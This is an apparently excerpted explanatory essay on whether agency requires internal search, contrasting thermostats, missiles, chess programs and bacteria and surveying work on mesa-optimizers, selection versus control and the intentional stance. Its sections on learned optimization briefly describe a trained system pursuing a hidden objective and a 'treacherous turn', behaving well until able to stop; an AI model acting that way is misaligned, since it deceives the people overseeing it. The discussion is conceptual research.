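# Internal Search, Feedback Control and Where Agency Begins

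## Search, control and the question of where agency begins

In the loosest sense, an agent is something that acts to bring about an outcome. People and animals are the standard cases. Writers on artificial intelligence also apply the word to machines, but they disagree about how simple a machine can be and still count as an agent. Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine must search, meaning compare possible actions internally before it acts, or whether correcting its course as it goes is enough.

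A thermostat and a chess program mark the two ends of the dispute. The thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C by switching the heating on when the measured temperature drops a little below the setting and off when it climbs a little above. The chess program wins games by generating possible moves and replies before each move, scoring the positions they lead to, and playing the move with the best score. Both reach their targets despite interference, from an open window or an opponent, but only the chess program compares alternatives on the way. People disagree about whether this makes it more of an agent, and about the point between the two at which a system becomes agent-like, meaning that it has some of the marks of an agent. They also disagree about which marks count.

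### The terms

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy fits on one line: heat if it is too cold, stop if it is too warm. The chess program also has a policy, since it picks a move for every position, but nobody could write out the full list of positions and moves. The program works out each move when the position comes up.

An *objective* is the quantity or condition that a system's choices are scored by or tend to bring about. The second sense is harder to apply. In the chess program, the score is written in the code. In other systems, an observer has to infer the objective from the system's behaviour, and two observers may infer different ones.

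*Feedback* is a loop in which a system changes the world and the changed world alters what the system does next. For example, a heater warms the air, and a thermostat switches it off once the air is warm enough. The loop needs a sensor, such as a thermometer, and an actuator, a part that acts on the world.

A *world model* is an internal representation that a system can use to work out what would happen if it acted in a given way. The chess program contains the rules of chess, so it can work out the position after a move without making the move. A simple thermostat has no world model, so it can't work out how warm the room will be in ten minutes if the heating stays on.

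*Planning* means choosing actions by working out where sequences of actions would lead. A planner can *search*, which means generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best, or it can use a formula. For example, it could find how hard to throw a ball to reach a window twenty metres away by simulating a thousand throws or by solving one equation. *Internal search*, the feature in dispute, is a computation inside a system that compares candidate actions or plans by a score before the system acts.

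### An optimizer by its insides

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses internal search to define a related term, "optimizer". An optimizer searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A system that meets an objective without such a search does not qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the optimizer is the cap's designer, who searched through the space of possible stoppers. Most neural networks that classify images are not optimizers either, because training has tuned them to make few errors and they do not themselves optimize anything.

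The paper applies the definition to a problem in machine learning. Training is a search through the possible settings of a network's parameters, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. The training process is therefore an optimizer, which the paper calls the *base optimizer*. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word that the paper gives as the opposite of "meta". Such a network has its own objective, the *mesa-objective*, which no programmer wrote down and which need not match the criterion used in training. In the paper's toy example, a maze-solving agent earns a reward for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red. The agent may learn the objective "reach doors" or the objective "reach red things". Both produce the same behavior in training, so the difference would show only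 when the doors were another color, such as blue.

Hubinger and colleagues were worried about an objective inside the system, so they considered behaviour alone a poor guide. They define a *behavioural objective* as the one an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does, but even a brick has one. If whatever the brick does scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the brick is a perfect maximizer. They look to the system's algorithm to separate trivial objectives like this from real ones.

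Their definition is therefore *structural*: it looks at the computation inside the system. A *behavioural* definition looks only at what a system does, or would do, in various circumstances. Consider a chess player that consists of an enormous table with a move stored for every position, all copied from a searching program. It plays exactly the games that the searching program would play, and a behavioural definition has to treat the two alike. Hubinger and colleagues do not: a model that learns the output for each input separately, they write, will never be a mesa-optimizer. (There are other places to look. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, draws the boundary around the whole physical system, which contains both the thing that optimizes and the thing it works on.)

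The table is a philosopher's thought experiment, and perhaps anything like it could arise only by copying from a searcher. *Agent structure problem* states a similar conjecture: a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. If that were true, the choice between the two kinds of definition would matter much less. But the entry describes the conjecture as "pre-formal", and it cannot support an argument until someone defines "agent-like behaviour" and "agent-like structure".

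### Selection and control

The first part of the 2019 paper appeared online on 31 May. On 2 June, Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) objected that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of things, and that the earlier paper had picked one without good reason to drop the other.

A *selection process* generates or receives many options, evaluates them and outputs one. Demski's standard case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds a candidate solution and measures how good it is. It can try any option in the space, the quality of an option does not depend on what the algorithm tried before, and only the final output matters. A *control process* acts on the world along a single path and steers by feedback. The standard case is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once and receives partial information on the way. Every turn of its fins affects both the result and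 the turns that remain possible.

*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) draws a distinction that sounds similar to Demski's but is different. It separates behaviour that a process such as evolution has selected for its results from behaviour guided by predictions. A program that searches the game tree of Connect Four counts as predictive under this distinction, but the same search is a clear case of selection in Demski's scheme. Demski's term describes how a process arrives at its output, regardless of where the process came from.

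An attempt to measure the two clusters sets them apart most clearly. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring an optimizer's strength by how small a target it hits. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes and a way to count them. If *p* is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Each bit corresponds to cutting the field of options in half. Picking the best of 1,024 options gives *p* = 1/1,024, or 10 bits, and picking the second best of eight gives *p* = 2/8, or 2 bits.

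These numbers can be measured almost objectively for a selection process, because an observer can count the options, read the scoring rule and compare the output with an option drawn at random. For the missile, there is no list of options. It made one flight and hit the aircraft, so the observer has to imagine the flights that would have missed. If the same missile with its fins locked would hit one time in four, the guidance counts as 2 bits. If the comparison is instead with a missile whose fins move at random, which hits one time in 1,024, the same flight counts as 10 bits. The missile is the same in both calculations, but the observer has chosen different alternatives. The observer also supplies the objective, since a missile need not contain any statement of what it is for. This is why Demski calls the measurement "fairly objective" for selection and "very subjective" for control.

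Others had run into the same difficulty without making this distinction. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what a random try could mean in a definition based on "a million random tries". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) went through several proposed formulas and had to assume a default distribution for all of them, meaning the probabilities of what would happen if the system did nothing or did something standard. One reader commented below the post that finding this default is basically the entire problem. A measure of effort has to account for the fact that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, for example. Measuring control remains an unsolved problem, but our inability to say how many bits a missile's guidance is worth is no reason to think that the guidance has no effect.

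Bits are useful for one more purpose, which is to show where the optimizing happens. Hubinger and colleagues use them in a small model of why training might produce a searcher at all. Let a system face *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization in total. The trained system may also do *x* bits of optimization itself each time it meets a situation, and to find a system capable of that costs training *f*(*x*) bits. Training has to spread what is left over all the situations, so each of them receives

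(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits altogether. Suppose every bit of search ability costs 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, a bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each, and training does better to tune the responses directly. With 500 situations it takes away a tenth of a bit, and search is a bargain. The break-even point is at 50. The authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it is one. It does make plain that search and ready-made responses are two ways of paying for the same performance. Engineers did the thermostat's optimizing before it left the factory, and a chess program does a large part of its own at the board.

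### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski compares five cases to ask where agency begins. A bottle cap does one job, possibly very well, but has no real sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both, and a rule for correcting the temperature when it is off. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but one can imagine similar devices, with many sensors and actuators, in which no single part stores it. Plants are like very complex thermostats with no apparent stored goal, yet Demski says they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments and can "clearly be thought of as relatively agentic". A guided missile adds a simple world model, which it uses to track its target. It probably plans by formula rather than search, although Demski is unsure about real missiles. The fifth case, a chess program, is a controller with a search inside it.

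The 2019 definition counts the chess program as an optimizer but not the missile. This is odd in one respect, because the missile, as Demski describes it, has an objective represented in a world model and computes how to achieve it. It fails to be an optimizer only because it solves an equation, whereas the chess program tries out moves. Demski thinks systems become agent-like "somewhere before this stage", but does not say where and offers no argument beyond the cases themselves. Demski does suggest that somebody might invent a measure of "control power" that would rate bottle caps very low and anything with complicated feedback loops high, whether or not it searches.

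The series is suggestive evidence at best. Several things change together from one case to the next, including complexity, so a reader who feels that a plant is more of an agent than a thermostat cannot tell which difference is responsible for the feeling. The cases also don't build on each other one feature at a time, since the thermostat stores its target and the plant, later in the series, apparently does not. Demski does not claim that the 2019 paper missed "one true distinction", and asks only for separate study of the different possible distinctions. Some of them matter for safety. On Demski's account, a learned system that steers powerfully without search could do serious damage in pursuit of the wrong thing, but not through an explicitly planned *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. There is a separate dispute over whether the term "mesa-optimizer"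 should cover such systems.

Selection and control are also hard to separate cleanly. Demski tries several criteria. One is that selection has perfect information about each option and control does not, but a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller, and gradient descent, which works from noisy estimates, is still selection. Another is that earlier choices alter later ones in control. This fails on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. No pull changes the odds of the next, yet Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler loses money on every bad pull. The best candidate is that only the end result matters in selection, while control has to do acceptably well throughout. Natural selection is a clear case of selection that breaks this rule, since it runs continuously on living populations.

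By the end of the post, Demski doubts that the distinction sorts objects at all and suggests that it may instead sort ways of analysing them. An analyst can treat a learning algorithm as a controller by asking, from outside, how its one final output performs in the world, and can treat a controller as a selector by looking inside it for the parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans. Both approaches are useful for a game-playing program. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Optimization*, in its May 2026 version, takes a similar view and calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process". It contrasts the chess program Stockfish with a ball rolling down a mountain. Predicting that Stockfish will win is far easier than predicting its next move, so it helps to think of the moves as aimed at winning. For the ball, following the slope step by step works better, because the ball will drop into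 the first pit it meets.

This doubt is serious for the word "controller" but less serious for the question about search. Whether a chess program generates and scores moves is a fact about its code, whatever viewpoint one takes, and a programmer can find the loop that does it. A trained neural network is a harder case because nobody wrote or labelled any search loop it may contain. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to establish whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks are so difficult to interpret and "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

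### Necessary, sufficient, or a matter of degree

"Does search make something an agent?" can mean several things, and different cases bear on each.

It can mean that search is necessary for agency. One clear example of an agent without internal search would refute this, and plants and missiles are the obvious candidates. A defender can reply that evolution or the engineers did the searching and the plant or missile only carries out the result. This reply works only if where and when the search took place matters to agency, and that needs an argument.

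It can mean that search is *sufficient*. Simulated annealing on a desktop computer has a search and an explicit objective, so it passes the 2019 test. But it only prints a list of numbers and stops, without sensing or changing anything outside the computer. Anyone who hesitates to call it an agent thinks that agency requires something besides search, and feedback from the world is a natural guess. Hubinger and colleagues make a related assumption, that search gives a system enough structure for one to expect coherent objectives from it, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

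It can also mean that search adds a *degree* of agency, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Testing this requires pairs of systems that do the same job, one with search and one without, and comparing how they act when their circumstances change. The toy model gives some reason to expect a difference, since a system that searches on the spot can fit its action to a situation nobody prepared it for. But the added agency may then come from the range of situations a system can handle, with search as merely the most efficient known way to widen that range.

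## The bottle cap and the thermostat

### What a feedback loop adds

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle by its shape. The thread holds a disc tight against the rim, so the water can't get past. The cap affects the water without being affected by it. If the bottle cracks and the water runs out, the cap stays as it was.

A thermostat's output depends on the effects of its earlier outputs. For example, a thermostat might turn a heater on when its thermometer reads below 19 °C and off when it reads above 21 °C. On a winter morning the room is at 17 °C, so the heater comes on. It stays on as the room warms past 19 °C, and the thermostat turns it off just above 21 °C. Heat leaks out through the walls until the room drops below 19 °C, and the heater comes on again. If somebody opens a window, the room cools faster, so the heater comes on sooner and runs for longer. The thermostat can respond without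 a window sensor because the open window changes the temperature it measures.

The two-degree gap stops the heater from switching rapidly on and off around a single threshold. It also means that at 20 °C the heater can be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last, so even this thermostat has one bit of memory.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that purpose consists of loops of this kind, in machines as well as animals. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The three men call behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but toward no final condition. A gun can be used for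 a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because the purpose is intrinsic to how it works. Its distance from the target controls what it does next, and the feedback is *negative* because the correction reduces the error.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. They rely on feedback for precision, and reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. But their scheme also includes purposeful behaviour that has no feedback while it is happening. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for new signals from the frog to correct the movement, so it has to rely on signals it received before the strike.

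The 1943 scheme classes behaviour as *active* only if the object itself supplies the energy for its response. This rules out a ball in a bowl, which could otherwise seem to have a purpose because it ends up at the bottom wherever it is released and rolls back when pushed. The ball rolls back with the energy of the push. A heater burns gas or draws current, and the cold draught that set it off supplied none of that energy.

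### Convergence despite disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint ignores the source of the energy and looks only at where things end up. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The system is the whole setup, not just the device.

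The bottle cap fails the test. The system is the bottle, the cap and the water, and the target is any arrangement with all the water inside. The only starting points that lead there already have all the water inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

The ball passes easily. Its basin is the whole inside of the bowl, its target is the lowest point, and it recovers from pushes. The thermostat also passes. *The ground of optimization* mentions a heat regulator only briefly, but the same test applies. A room that starts at 5 °C or 28 °C on a winter day is between 19 and 21 °C some hours later and stays roughly there. The basin has an edge, because on a summer day with 30 °C outside, the thermostat can only leave the heater off, and a hot room stays hot. Flint expects every basin to have an edge somewhere,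 so this does not disqualify the thermostat.

Many people will feel that a definition of optimization is wrong if it includes the ball in the bowl. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization" and says that most attempts at a definition include them, but that people care about optimization because it is in some sense surprising or impressive. Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. A barrier in its path would stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The system of ball, bowl and robot therefore recovers from more kinds of disturbance than the ball and bowl alone.

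The thermostat also does better than the ball on *retargetability*, Flint's measure of whether a tiny change to the system gives it a new target. A small turn of the dial makes the room settle around 23 °C, whereas moving the ball's resting place requires reshaping the bowl.

Flint offers these as measures of optimization, not as a definition of an agent. He treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimizing systems, so a thermostat can pass the test without being an agent. The definition of an optimizing system also doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin a target set has to be, so a system that avoids just one of a million configurations would seem to barely qualify.

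### Three beliefs and a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from the observer instead. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* toward a thing predicts its behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the *physical stance*, which means predicting from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. An observer can take either stance toward anything, so what matters is whether the intentional one helps predict the thing's behaviour.

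The intentional stance doesn't help with a falling stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that someone who says the stone falls because it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. Similarly, the ball in the bowl swings past the bottom several times before it stops. We wouldn't expect this from a desire to reach the bottom, but ordinary mechanics predicts every swing. If we say the bottle cap wants to hold water in, we can predict that it will stay where it is, but we could predict that without the desire. The stance begins to be useful with the thermostat, which Dennett calls the simplest artifact that can sustain it.

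*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat that also switches at one degree either side of its setting. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. According to the paper, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It also doesn't understand the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

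McCarthy distinguishes whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. The ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He claims, "partly as a provocation", that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate, but he sees only "modest intellectual benefit" in doing so, since engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without it.

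Ascribing beliefs to thermostats still has some benefit. The same three beliefs fit a thermostat whether it contains a bent metal strip or a chip. They also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, one could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was wrong. A stuck valve had kept the downstairs controller from shutting off the flow.

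McCarthy prefers the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for the behaviour, so his view does not give beliefs to everything. A stone's behaviour can be explained without any beliefs, and so can the bottle cap's and the ball's. He also does not go by complexity, which made Demski's series of cases less clear. A car is far more complicated than a thermostat, but McCarthy finds it harder to say what a car believes.

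### Describing behaviour by its goal

"Helps the observer" is a loose criterion, and Orseau and colleagues turned it into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal, and predicts that the system will do whatever serves the goal best, apart from occasional errors. An observer who starts with even odds between the two then updates on the observed behaviour by Bayes' rule:

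P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the behaviour, and *D* is the corresponding probability for the device descriptions. In the general version, each device description starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. A description contributes more to *D* if it is short and predicts the behaviour accurately.

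The paper tests this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description is a table that gives the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. An agent description names a balloon to head for. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions were favoured by about 900 to 1. They were also favoured when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. Following the walls was classed as device behaviour, because "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the triangle's path better than a desire to avoid walls does.

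In the paper's informal discussion, a stone and a ball are easier to describe by physics than by goals. The bottle cap has hardly any behaviour to describe, and no goal is shorter to state than "stays put". The thermostat is "on the knife edge" because the rule "If the temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command".

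The sharpness of the edge depends on how one words the goal. Suppose the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C. At 20 °C, heating and not heating both serve it, and the paper's formula splits the probability evenly between equally good actions. The two-threshold rule predicts exactly what the heater does, so each reading inside the gap doubles the odds in favour of the device, and ten readings make them 1,024 to 1. Now change the goal to "keep the room between 19 and 21 °C and switch as rarely as possible". This goal predicts the heater's behaviour as well as the rule does, so further readings no longer favour either. The thermostat is the same in both cases, and only the observer's list of candidate goals has changed. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and call their probability subjective because it reflects what the observer already knows and assumes.

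Their test does not require internal search. One of their examples is the policy network from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence, so there is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it.

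### Swapping the heater for a cooler

The compression test uses only what a system actually does, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues consider a mistake in *Discovering Agents* (2022). A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow, so a test of actual behaviour might class it as an agent. They instead propose a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

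Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials will start going left. Its policy changes because its actions now lead to different results.

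A thermostat can handle some changes of this kind without changing its policy. If its heater is weaker, the heater runs for longer, but the rule is still "on below 19, off above 21". Feedback can compensate for a change in the strength of the heater's effect, as long as the heater can still outpace the heat loss, but not for a change in the effect's direction.

If a cooler replaces the heater on the same wires and the room is at 18 °C, the thermostat switches the cooler on because the reading is below 19 °C. The room drops to 17 °C, then to 16 °C, and the cooler keeps running until it can't make the room any colder. In a room at 24 °C, where cooling would help, the thermostat keeps the cooler off. The rule that used to bring the room back to 20 °C now drives it away, and nothing in the thermostat will reverse the rule.

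By this test the thermostat is not an agent, as Kenton and colleagues say. The bottle cap fails the test, as the rock does, because it would not grow to fit a wider neck. The ball has no policy to change, and if someone turns the bowl upside down, it rolls off the side.

But Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, because the combination does adapt. If the designers had known that the thermostat would be wired to a cooler, they would probably have built it the other way round. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (by trial, error and reward) similarly. After training, the policy is frozen and will not adapt, so it is not an agent in general, but the training process is. They consider it important that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

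Under the same allowance, the bottle cap together with its design process also counts as an agent, because its designers would have made wider caps if bottle necks had been wider. The rock still doesn't count, because nobody shaped it to fit the pipe. With the designers included, the test separates things made for a purpose from things that work by accident, but it doesn't separate a thermostat from a bottle cap. Testing the objects by themselves doesn't separate them either, because both fail. Flint's test does distinguish them, because the thermostat uses feedback to correct disturbances and the bottle cap doesn't.

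### Must an agent compare alternatives?

None of these tests requires a system to compare options before it acts. Other writers think this makes the tests too lenient. The dispute is old. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) cites authors who class thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, and others who reply that a thermostat behaves in some ways like an agent but isn't one.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that a thermostat is not an agent because it "merely reacts" and has no internal dynamics that would let it evaluate alternative possibilities. They also object to behavioural definitions of agency in general. If outward behaviour is the only evidence of agency, they argue, it becomes the definition, and anything that imitates an agent well enough counts as one.

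Instead of judging agency by behaviour, the paper proposes three classes of information processing. Class I systems map inputs to outputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but a fixed rule, and Class III systems have a rule that changes with their own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough. The paper classifies thermostats inconsistently, listing on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. By its definitions, a thermostat with a gap between its thresholds belongs in Class II because it has one bit of memory. Neither kind reaches Class III. A more serious problem is that the formal condition does not match the informal complaint. A system can change its own rule by trial and error without ever comparing two options before it acts, so Class III is closer to the causal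 test than to a requirement of search.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The exercise is worth +5, getting wet is worth −10, and the chance of rain is 0.8, so walking has an expected value of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus scores higher, the person takes the bus. A thermostat does none of this, and they would call it agent-like only in a "broad and metaphorical sense".

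One can object that this builds deliberation into the definition. If agents are by definition things that weigh alternatives, then a chess program is an agent and a thermostat isn't, but that doesn't tell us what difference the weighing makes. Adlam and colleagues more or less grant this. They say that there is no single correct notion of agency, and that they chose theirs to find out whether human-style deliberation is possible in a purely quantum system, which makes it a sensible choice for that purpose. They also cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternatives that led to different outcomes. But those experiments are about when people *feel* that they are acting. Someone who catches a falling glass before there is time to consider anything has still acted for a reason.

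Thermostats can be excluded on grounds that don't beg the question in this way. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from the causal definition and set three requirements for what they call functional agency: actions directed at an objective, some representation of how actions relate to outcomes, and adaptation when that relation changes. A thermostat meets the first in its simplest form but neither of the others. None of the requirements involves comparing options, and an experimenter can test for adaptation by swapping the heater for a cooler. Miehling and colleagues also describe functional agency as a spectrum, which is a little hard to reconcile with excluding the thermostat altogether.

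A more relaxed position is to study "as-if" agency without deciding where agency begins. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* explains that, on this view, a theory of agency should not ignore thermostats, even if they do lack some important property. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. That may be right about interpretation, but some differences between systems don't depend on the interpreter. For example, whether a controller reverses its rule when someone installs a cooler is a matter of fact.

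### Which way control runs, and what the goal is about

Anyone who credits the thermostat with even a little agency must answer two further objections. The first is that a feedback loop has no beginning. The thermostat's switch changes the temperature of the room, which in turn changes the switch, so we could also say that the room controls the thermostat.

A disturbance shows the difference. Suppose the heater gives 2 kilowatts and the room loses 1 kilowatt through its walls, so the heater runs half the time. Someone opens a window and the loss rises to 1.5 kilowatts. The heater now runs three-quarters of the time, and this change keeps the room at roughly 19 to 21 °C. If the room were controlling the thermostat, we should expect changes in the room to hold some feature of the thermostat steady, and the running time isn't steady. The dial is further evidence that the thermostat controls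 the room. Turning it changes the temperature, whereas better insulation changes the running time but not the temperature band.

This answers the objection for a thermostat, which has an obvious dial, a sensor and a switch. It may not work for every feedback loop, since in some systems both sides hold something steady. Flint avoids the problem by not dividing the system into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. But without that division, we can say only that the whole room is an optimizing system, not which part of it, if any, is the agent.

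The second objection, which Dennett has raised, is that there is very little to the thermostat's goal. Its switch closes when a signal is below one mark and opens when the signal is above another. The same device would keep the water level in a bath steady if it were connected to a float and a tap, or hold a car's speed if it were connected to the speedometer and throttle. Nothing inside the device is about temperature, so it seems wrong to say that it wants the room to be warm.

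Part of the answer is that the goal belongs to the installed system, not to the box on the wall. With this thermometer, heater and room, the loop regulates only temperature. Thinness is also a matter of degree. A heating controller that also measured humidity, checked whether anyone was home and adjusted the blinds would be much harder to reuse for a bath.

Reuse can't be a defect in itself, because people admire it in a planning program that can play several games. But such a program can use the rules of a new game to work out which moves serve its new goal, whereas the thermostat works in the bath only if somebody has connected it so that "on" raises the water. If somebody wires it to the drain by mistake, it will hold the drain open whenever the water is too low.

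## Bacteria and plants

A thermostat needs people to wire it up, set its target temperature and supply its power. Bacteria and plants also use feedback to regulate their conditions, but they build their own parts, and their survival depends on how well the regulation works. Neither seems to contain an internal search or a stored description of a goal. If they are still agents, then agency requires neither of these.

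### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. While all the motors that drive the flagella turn counterclockwise, the cell travels in a nearly straight line, a movement called a *run* that typically lasts a few seconds. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the cell *tumbles* and then sets off in a new, random direction.

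The cell can't steer toward food, but it can change how long its runs last. It becomes less likely to tumble if the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises during a run, and more likely to tumble if the concentration falls. Comparing concentrations over time in this way is called *temporal* sensing. Some other cells use *spatial* sensing, comparing the concentration at the front with the concentration at the back. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats the experiments of Berg and others as having established that *E. coli* uses temporal sensing.

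A small bias in run length is enough to move a cell up a gradient, even though it picks its directions at random. Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last three seconds when the concentration is rising and two seconds when it is falling. One run each way takes it 60 micrometres up the gradient and 40 back, so it gains 20 micrometres every five seconds.

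To swim toward an attractant, the cell has to compare the attractant's present concentration with a recent one. Its receptors sit in clusters and control an enzyme, CheA, whose activity makes the motors reverse. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active within a tenth of a second, according to *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, and the cell tumbles less. If nothing else happened, a cell in surroundings rich in attractant would hardly tumble at all, whichever way it was going.

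A slower process prevents this. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and another called CheB removes them. More tags make CheA more active. The number of tags depends in turn on CheA's activity, and in its simplest form the relation is

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*)

where *m* is the level of tagging, *a* is the activity, *a*₀ is a preset level of activity and *k* sets the speed. Attractant pushes *a* below *a*₀, so *m* rises, which brings *a* back up. The tagging stops changing only when *a* equals *a*₀, whatever the concentration is by then. Engineers call this *integral feedback*, because *m* adds up all the past differences between *a* and *a*₀.

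Suppose a sudden rise in attractant cuts the activity from 10 units to 6, and the tagging closes half the remaining gap every five seconds. The activity is back at 8 after five seconds and at 9 after ten. A steady concentration therefore soon stops affecting the cell, while a rising one keeps the activity below 10 and the runs long. The tagging lags behind the concentration, so it serves as a short memory of the recent concentration.

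*Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* gives a tagging time of about 1 to 30 seconds. The time depends on the size of the change. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* gives a few seconds for small stimuli and around ten minutes for aspartate at one millimole per litre. The return to the preset level is less exact than the equation implies. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that it became increasingly imprecise at higher concentrations of attractant.

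The system is nonetheless very sensitive. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* cites experiments in which *E. coli* sensed gradients with a length scale of about 10,000 micrometres, or one centimetre. Over a 40-micrometre run up such a gradient, the concentration rises by only about 0.4 percent. The cell averages its noisy signal over roughly a tenth of a second, which the theory predicts is long enough to detect the difference.

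### What the bacterium lacks

A bacterium detects whether a stimulus is getting stronger or weaker while its flagella turn one way or the other, but nothing in the cell represents how far it has moved or where the food is.

*E. coli* compares the present with the recent past, rather than comparing runs it might make next. The "search for food" that biologists describe takes place in the water, where the cell uses time and energy on every run in the wrong direction. In the terms of *Selection vs Control*, it is therefore a controller.

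The preset activity *a*₀ is closer to the zero mark on a scale than to a thermostat setting. The activity returns to about the same level in rich water and in poor water, so we cannot tell from its return whether the cell has found food. No part of the cell stores a target concentration, and the cell keeps climbing as long as the concentration keeps rising and its receptors can still register the change.

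The cell also shares a weakness with the thermostat wired to a cooler. If a mutation reversed CheA's effect on the motors, the cell would make longer runs away from food. The tagging would still return CheA's activity to its preset level, but it would not correct the direction of the response. A population of bacteria could evolve a correction, but an individual cell could not learn one.

As a controller, the bacterium is more sensitive than a thermostat and has a better memory, but it is not obviously a different kind of thing. The larger difference is that a thermostat makes none of its own parts, while swimming helps the bacterium reach the food it uses to make new receptors, motors and membrane, and to get the energy to run them.

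### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) base their definition on this difference. They start by describing an agent, in terms they hope nobody will dispute, as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derive three conditions, and hold that a system must meet all three to be an agent.

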